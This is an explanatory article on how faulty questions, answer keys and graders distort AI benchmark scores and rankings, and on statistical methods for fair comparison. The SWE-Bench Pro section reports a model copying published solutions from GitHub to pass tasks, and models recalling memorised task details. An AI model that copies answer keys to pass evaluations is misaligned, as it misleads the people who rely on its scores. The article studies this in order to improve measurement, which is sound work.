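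Faulty questions can help to detect memorised answers. If the answer key to a calculation is a twelve-digit number with one wrong digit, a model that solves the problem correctly will not match it, and a model that makes its own mistake will almost never match it either. A model that does match the key has very likely seen it before. Designers who correct a benchmark could keep the old wrong keys for this purpose.

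### How a model passed 80% of a benchmark that was 30% broken

SWE-Bench Pro gives an AI model a code repository and a request for a change, then runs hidden tests on the model's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the ceiling would be about 70%, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

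OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that compared each task's instructions, its tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading nearby code, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so some of those may also be faulty.

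A pass rate of 80.3% means the best model passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 flagged as broken in the agents' review, or 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. Evidently, models can still solve some of the tasks classed as broken in this audit.

One reason a model can reach or pass an estimated limit is that some tests are too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, a store that keeps data for quick reuse. The hidden tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a program passes even if its save function does nothing and its retrieve function always reports finding nothing. The task is broken in a way that raises scores instead of lowering them.

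Lenient tests are common in benchmarks of this kind because developers usually write tests to confirm one change. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by generating plausible but wrong solutions and writing tests that rejected them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted solutions from the top 30 submissions.

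But lenient tests can't fully explain the 80.3%. They were the main fault in about 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (4.1%) according to the agents' review, and in about 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers. The best model must have passed 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Even if it passed every task with lenient tests, at least 26 or 36 of the tasks it passed were broken in some other way.

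Many of those tasks probably had overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu describe a task in the web framework Django, where a date form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The instructions are only to stop the crash, but the hidden test passes only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returned the original input would fail. A model can still pass if it happens to choose "0-0-0" or has memorized the real fix.

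To find such tasks, Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges compare instructions with tests. The judges flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 23% of those in SWE-bench Verified. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Part of this gap could be because flagged tasks are harder, but the gap still exceeded 50 points among tasks of similar difficulty.

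The 31% is a rough estimate of how often a good model passes an over-strict test. If the same rate held for the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the ceiling would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.31, or 79%, which is close to the observed 80.3%. But a model would have to solve every sound task to reach that ceiling, and one that solved 88% of them would score about 71%. The best model may have been much better than the average top submission on Verified, or it may have had help.

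Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark, more than enough to close the gap. This may not have been the model that scored 80.3%, but it shows that the highest scores on the old version may not reflect programming skill alone.

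Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This does not mean the ceiling was 34%, because many of the repairs only changed how the grading program ran or read the tests, and earlier model runs had already solved nine of 27 tasks whose defective instructions the team rewrote.

Without access to GitHub, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, failing only four. Each task is solved by at least one leading model, so the new ceiling is 100% or very close to it. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the original version.

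### Whether the last errors are only label noise

Developers often stop using a benchmark when models reach 90% or 95%, because they assume the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. To test this assumption, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks until a perfect score should be possible. They called the results platinum benchmarks.

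They gave each question to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for instance, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. For questions about pictures, where the original benchmark had no single key, they relabelled the whole sample.

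They could then compare the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

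Vendrow and colleagues could compare errors caused by faults in the benchmark with the models' own errors on fourteen benchmarks. Benchmark faults caused more than half of the errors on eight of them, while most of the errors on the other six were the models' own. The usual assumption was right for HotpotQA and badly wrong for Winograd, but readers could not have used the original scores to tell these cases apart.

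Some of the real errors were surprisingly basic. In one Winograd question, a person who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, still made five mistakes on the 195 cleaned Winograd questions and two on the 274 from GSM8K.

Other errors followed a pattern. When asked how many buses a school needed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737, then rounded up to 738 although there was no remainder. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event in more than 85% of cases. A faulty answer key can't explain these errors, because Vendrow and colleagues reproduced them with newly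 generated questions.

Their cleaning could have missed some wrong answer keys because, except in the picture questions, they didn't inspect questions that every model had answered "correctly". If every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the error would remain. The cleaned benchmarks could then understate the models' errors, but this doesn't weaken the finding that some errors are real.

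The models in that study date from January 2025 or earlier, and later audits attribute far fewer errors to the models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine questions from six benchmarks. For three sets based on existing exercises and exams, they audited questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In 148 of these 152 cases, the fault was in the question, the answer key or the grader, and in the other four the model was wrong. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

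That doesn't mean the model makes almost no mistakes in physics. The audit covered only questions the model had missed every time, where a fault is the most likely cause, and not those it sometimes got right. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 90% and 95% on the three sets. On three harder benchmarks with original questions by experts, its corrected scores were 79%, 87% and 88%. These averages still leave many failed attempts, though graders may have wrongly rejected some.

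Models still make some real errors even on GSM8K. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets one of its questions wrong. People get it wrong too, and it is effectively a trick question, though probably by accident. Epoch AI considers such cases increasingly hard to find and doubts that they matter much in practice, since a model working on a longer task would often detect its own mistake.

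### When LMCA will stop separating models

Cooper and colleagues forecast that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. That date depends on both the trend in scores and their estimated ceiling of 85, so any error in the ceiling would change it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the best model scored 70 in August 2026, scores rise by one point a month, and the benchmark starts to saturate three points below its ceiling. Based on the earlier estimates of how well LMCA's raters agree, the ceiling could be as low as 75, or as high as 92 if the published 85 is an uncorrected figure.

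| True ceiling | Saturation starts at | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72 | October 2026 |
| 85 | 82 | August 2027 |
| 92 | 89 | March 2028 |

In this example, each point of error in the ceiling moves the date by one month. If scores rose by only half a point a month, the shift would be two months. Uncertainty about the ceiling alone therefore makes the date uncertain by well over a year, even if the trend continues.

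A model might also score above 85 by learning the particular tastes of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. This would be the likely explanation if the model's lead over its rivals disappeared when they were all scored against other experts' ratings.

If scores level off below the estimated ceiling of 85, at 75 for example, the cause could be noisier ratings than the designers thought or a real limit in the models. Averaging ratings from four equally good raters could settle the question, because it would raise every model's score by an amount that depends on how noisy the single ratings were. If the ceiling for single ratings really is 85, a model at 75 would rise to about 84, while an ideal judge would reach 96. If the ceiling was only 75, the same model would rise to about 91, level with an ideal judge, which would mean that noise in the ratings had limited its score.

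## How faulty questions and manual checking change comparisons between models

Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are faulty. Model A gets 95% of the sound questions right and model B gets 90%. On the faulty questions, each model matches the answer key 25% of the time. A then scores 81% and B scores 77%, so the faulty questions cut A's lead from five percentage points to four.

They have also made the lead less certain. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores on *n* items, and the models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is

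SE of the gap = √( (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n* )

The standard error of A's lead is 1.8 points on all 1,000 items, so the lead is 2.2 standard errors. On the 800 sound items alone, the standard error is 1.3 points and the lead is 3.8 standard errors. The shorter test gives a clearer result because answers to the faulty items added randomness without showing which model was better. About 270 sound items would separate the two models as well as the original 1,000 did.

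Reviewers can therefore make some mistakes without invalidating the comparison. If they also threw out 100 sound items, chosen without regard to which model had answered them correctly, A's lead would still be 3.6 standard errors.

### When faults can reverse a ranking

A and B did equally well on the faulty items in this example, so the faults could only shrink the gap. Suppose instead that A leads by *s* points on the sound items and B leads by *f* points on the faulty ones. If *e* is the share of items that are faulty,

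A's lead on the whole test = (1 − *e*) × *s* − *e* × *f*

B comes out ahead if *f* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*) / *e*. For a five-point lead on the sound items, this gives:

| Share of faulty items | Lead B needs on the faulty items |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95 points |
| 10% | 45 points |
| 20% | 20 points |
| 50% | 5 points |

Random typing errors in an answer key are unlikely to give one model a 20-point advantage. The errors have to be connected to the model in some way, for example because a related model wrote the key. If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a successor to the model that wrote it matches 60% of those wrong answers while a rival matches 25%, the successor gains seven points on the rival. A Google model labeled the Tamil speech test, but only about 3% of the labels are wrong, so a model that shared every mistake would gain at most about three points.

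Memorised solutions can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions never mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks, so the others probably had some of the same advantage.

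Rare faults usually don't change how models rank. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied ten widely used sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Correcting or removing the errors found in ImageNet left the ranking of 34 image classifiers essentially unchanged. Later corrections to FrontierMath and ImageNet-Hard also did little to change the order of models there.

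The models' order was very different on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures alone. NASNet, a large classifier, came first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated worse test sets by randomly removing correctly labelled pictures. Once 9% of the remaining pictures were mislabelled, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 under the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher under the original labels.

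They suggest that large models learn the annotators' habitual mistakes. But the program used a ResNet-50 to find the suspicious labels and propose replacements, so the corrected labels favour classifiers that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself came second on these pictures, just behind ResNet-18, so the method may have produced much of the reversal.

### Half the answers wrong

BIRD tests how well a system turns plain-English questions into queries in the database language SQL, and it has enough faults to change how systems rank. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, took a random sample of 100 of the 1,534 items in its public development set and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 systems on both versions. The rank correlation between the old order and the new was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. CHESS's score rose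 from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh.

Some of the faults rewarded a particular mistake. In several items, the annotators had forgotten to tell the database to ignore duplicates when counting. CHESS's queries ignored duplicates and were marked wrong. Queries from another system, SFT CodeS-15B, counted duplicates on two of the same items and were marked right until the items were corrected.

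The ranking may have changed less than the correlation of 0.32 suggests, because with only 16 systems the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The small sample of questions is probably not the main cause of the change, since the ranking on the 100 uncorrected items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. A better reason for caution is that the new answer keys may favour o3's reading of ambiguous questions, because Jin and colleagues revised items over up to three rounds to reach agreement with a checking program built on OpenAI's o3.

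BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set that is separate from the development set. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the development set is faulty and reports that the two sets rank closely matched systems in the same order more often than expected. Shared annotation errors would explain this, but small real differences between the systems could too.

### A grader that changed the winner

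A faulty grader can favour a model even when every question and answer key is sound. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and called the result Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing information, and set aside 247 that an automatic grader could not mark fairly, such as requests for a proof or questions about a missing picture.

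They then had two graders mark the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems: Omni-Judge, a model the original designers had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Kimi leads Gemini by 3.6 points under Omni-Judge and trails it by 3.1 points under GPT-5 mini. Each gap is more than four standard errors wide, so the ranking would look statistically reliable to a reader who saw only one grader's results. Standard errors don't account for a grader's consistent mistakes.

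Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which grader was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor its answer key was at fault. Its usual error was treating equal expressions as different, such as (3 + √93)/6 and 1/2 + √93/6.

GPT-5's total changed by only 1.1 points, about 44 problems, despite the 338 disagreements. Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of its errors cancelled out. They did not cancel for Gemini, whose marks from Omni-Judge on the hardest quarter of the problems were 12 points lower than those from GPT-5 mini. Kimi's marks on the same problems were about 4 points higher. The mathematicians audited only GPT-5's answers, so the reason for this difference is uncertain, but Gemini may write its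 answers in forms that Omni-Judge handles badly.

The scores show no sign that GPT-5 mini favoured GPT-5, which comes from the same company, since GPT-5 gained much less from the change of grader than Gemini did. A weakness of GPT-5 mini as a grader is that it is instructed to treat the key as correct. Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the keys, but they found 11 wrong or incomplete ones among the 100 disagreements. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 2 and 9, and GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong.

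Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes how a better answer checker also changed mathematics scores and rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### When too few sound questions remain

Removing faulty questions can also leave too few to compare models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark was faulty, but in virology they found faults in 57 of the 100 questions, which leaves 43. About a third of the 100 had the wrong answer marked as correct. For example, the marked answer to a question about preventing future Ebola outbreaks is to send European and American army teams to West Africa.

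Some models' ranks changed considerably on the checked questions, known as MMLU-Redux. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among ten models to a four-way tie for first. On the original questions it also ranked 16th on a long public leaderboard, but that rank can't be compared directly with first place among ten models.

Even that change means little, because only 43 sound virology questions remained. The ten models scored 86% to 93% on them, which is 37 to 40 right answers, so first and last place differ by three questions and first and fifth by one. The rise in scores is much better evidence of how faulty questions affect results. All ten models had scored between 55% and 60% on the original questions, which made them look mediocre at a subject they knew well.

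In the same study, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, a drop that faulty questions can't explain. Removing them could lower the score this much only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, far more than even in virology. Two versions of Gemini rose from about 40% to about 95%. The original scores came from the public leaderboard, so the models may have refused questions in one run but not the other, or formatted their answers differently.

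Gema and colleagues also noticed that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models had memorised the wrong answer keys. This is possible, but the faulty questions include badly worded ones whose keys are correct, and a model could get those right without having memorised the keys.

### Comparing models item by item

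GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is a more typical size for a carefully checked benchmark. A model that scores 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. For two such models with unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, so their scores would have to differ by 4.3 points, or about nine questions, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. At lower scores, the gap would have to be even wider. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

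A *paired comparison* narrows the margin by using the fact that both models answered the same questions. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Let *b* be the number that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right. A leads by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the standard error of that lead is

paired SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

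Suppose model A misses 8 of 198 questions and model B misses 16, a gap of 4.0 points. If the mistakes were unrelated, the gap would be 1.7 standard errors. But suppose the records show that both models missed seven of the same questions. B then missed nine that A got right, and A missed one that B got right. The paired standard error is 1.6 points, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors.

With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and ten would split 9–1 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. If the models had instead missed only one question in common, there would be 22 disagreements, split 15–7. Equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 13% of the time, so the same two scores would be much weaker evidence that one model is better.

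*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparison wherever possible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how much it helps, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models with similar scores, the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. These models tend to get the same questions wrong, so they disagree about half as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

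For two models near 95% on 198 items, this reduces the necessary gap from 4.3 points to about 3.0. The gap can't be smaller when each model answers once, because the coin-toss test requires at least six disagreements, all in the same model's favour, and six of 198 questions is 3.0 points.

Asking each question several times and averaging the marks can further reduce the margin needed to tell two models apart. A model's score varies partly with the choice of questions and partly because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging reduces only the variation between answers, but Wang found that this is typically the larger part in paired comparisons, which compare models question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing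 and averaging.

Miller gives a similar example for 198 questions of widely varying difficulty. He calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap between models that a test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. A small error in one of the variances makes both figures too high, and on his assumptions they should be 12.9 and 6.8.

Like adding questions, though, averaging does nothing about faulty items.

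Leaderboards also involve many comparisons at once. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers a correction called Holm's procedure, which ranks the pairs by how unlikely their gaps would be under pure chance. For the least likely of the 45 gaps to count as significant, its probability must be below 0.05/45, or 0.11%. With 198 items and scores near 95%, that requires a paired gap of about five points. If several models score about 95%, another model would therefore have to score close to 100% for the test to show that it is better.

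### Items that share a text

All these calculations assume independent items, which several questions about one passage usually are not. The remedy is to treat each passage as one observation. For every item, take the difference between the two models' marks and subtract the average difference. Add up the results within each passage to get a total *D*. With *n* items in all,

clustered SE = √( *D*₁² + *D*₂² + … ) / *n*

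If a model's advantages are scattered at random within a passage, they largely cancel in *D*, and the standard error is close to the ordinary paired one. If they all have the same sign, *D* and the standard error are both large.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied the single-model version to DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so those questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The increase was only 10% for RACE-H, a set of school reading questions with about three per passage.

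Comparing models on LMCA requires treating each position text as a unit. One way to do this is to repeatedly draw whole positions at random, with all their arguments, and recalculate the gap between the models each time. A simple clustered formula isn't enough for TASTE, because a pair may share either of its proposals with other pairs, so the pairs don't divide into separate groups.

Published margins often leave out such sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A stated margin of 3 points should then be 5 to 7.5 points.

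### How checking can favour a model

Manual checking can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose a benchmark has 900 sound questions and 100 with wrong answer keys. Models A and B make unrelated mistakes, but each gets 90% of the sound questions right and matches 30% of the wrong keys, so both score 84%.

A's developer now reviews only the items that A failed and removes the 70 that have wrong keys. A loses no marks, but B loses about 21, because its answers had matched that many of the wrong keys. On the 930 remaining items, A scores 90.3% and B 88.1%. If the developer corrects the keys instead, and both models had given the right answer wherever they didn't match the wrong one, A's lead grows to 4.2 points. The result is unfair even though each removal or correction is justified, because the 30 wrong keys that helped A remain in the test.

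It makes sense for developers to start by checking the questions their own model failed, which are more likely to be faulty. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and about 82 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. OpenAI used the audit to justify no longer reporting the benchmark, rather than to publish a corrected ranking. If it had deleted the 82 tasks, o3 would have gained an advantage over any model that had passed some of them. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not review.

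The bias is harder to notice when a model helps to choose which items to review. A model that checks for wrong answer keys will mostly flag those that differ from its own answers and tend to miss wrong keys that match them, so reviewing its flags is much like reviewing the questions it was marked wrong on. Human reviewers who confirm each flag can prevent false corrections, but they can't remove the bias if they never see the faulty items that the model didn't flag.

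Reviewers may also judge a complaint more generously if they know which model it would help. Different testers may leave out different items for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would solve.

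### Ways to keep a review fair

The simplest safeguard is to choose which questions to review by a rule that treats all models alike, such as every question that at least one of them failed. In the example above, this would find 91 of the 100 wrong keys and leave A and B with equal scores. It would miss the nine wrong keys that both models' answers matched.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged items shows how many errors a targeted review missed. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine one unflagged ImageNet picture from each of the 1,000 classes, and 16% had label errors. The rate was higher among flagged pictures, at 41%, but 89% of all pictures were unflagged, so including the missed errors raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%. The experts averaged 67 seconds per picture, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers.

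Reviewers should judge an item before they learn which model their decision would help. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers form their own view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. To find a grader's mistakes, reviewers have to read models' answers, but they can read answers from several models in random order with the names removed. They may still recognise a model by its style.

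Designers can publish scores on both the original and the corrected version, using the same items for every model. If they remove the faulty items and leave the rest unchanged, readers can then work out how the models compared on the removed items:

lead on removed items = (lead on all items − (1 − *e*) × lead on kept items) / *e*

Suppose reviewers removed 20% of the questions, and model A leads model B by five points on the rest. If A led by four points on the original test, the models did equally well on the removed questions. If A led by only one point, B did 15 points better on them, and someone should check whether B had memorised the answer keys, made the same mistakes as the person who wrote them, or benefited from the way answers were graded. A sudden change in A's favour should also be checked, because reviewing the questions A failed would produce one.

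Wang asks leaderboards to release each model's result on every question, preferably with several answers to each. Outsiders could then make paired comparisons and recalculate the ranking whenever someone finds another fault.
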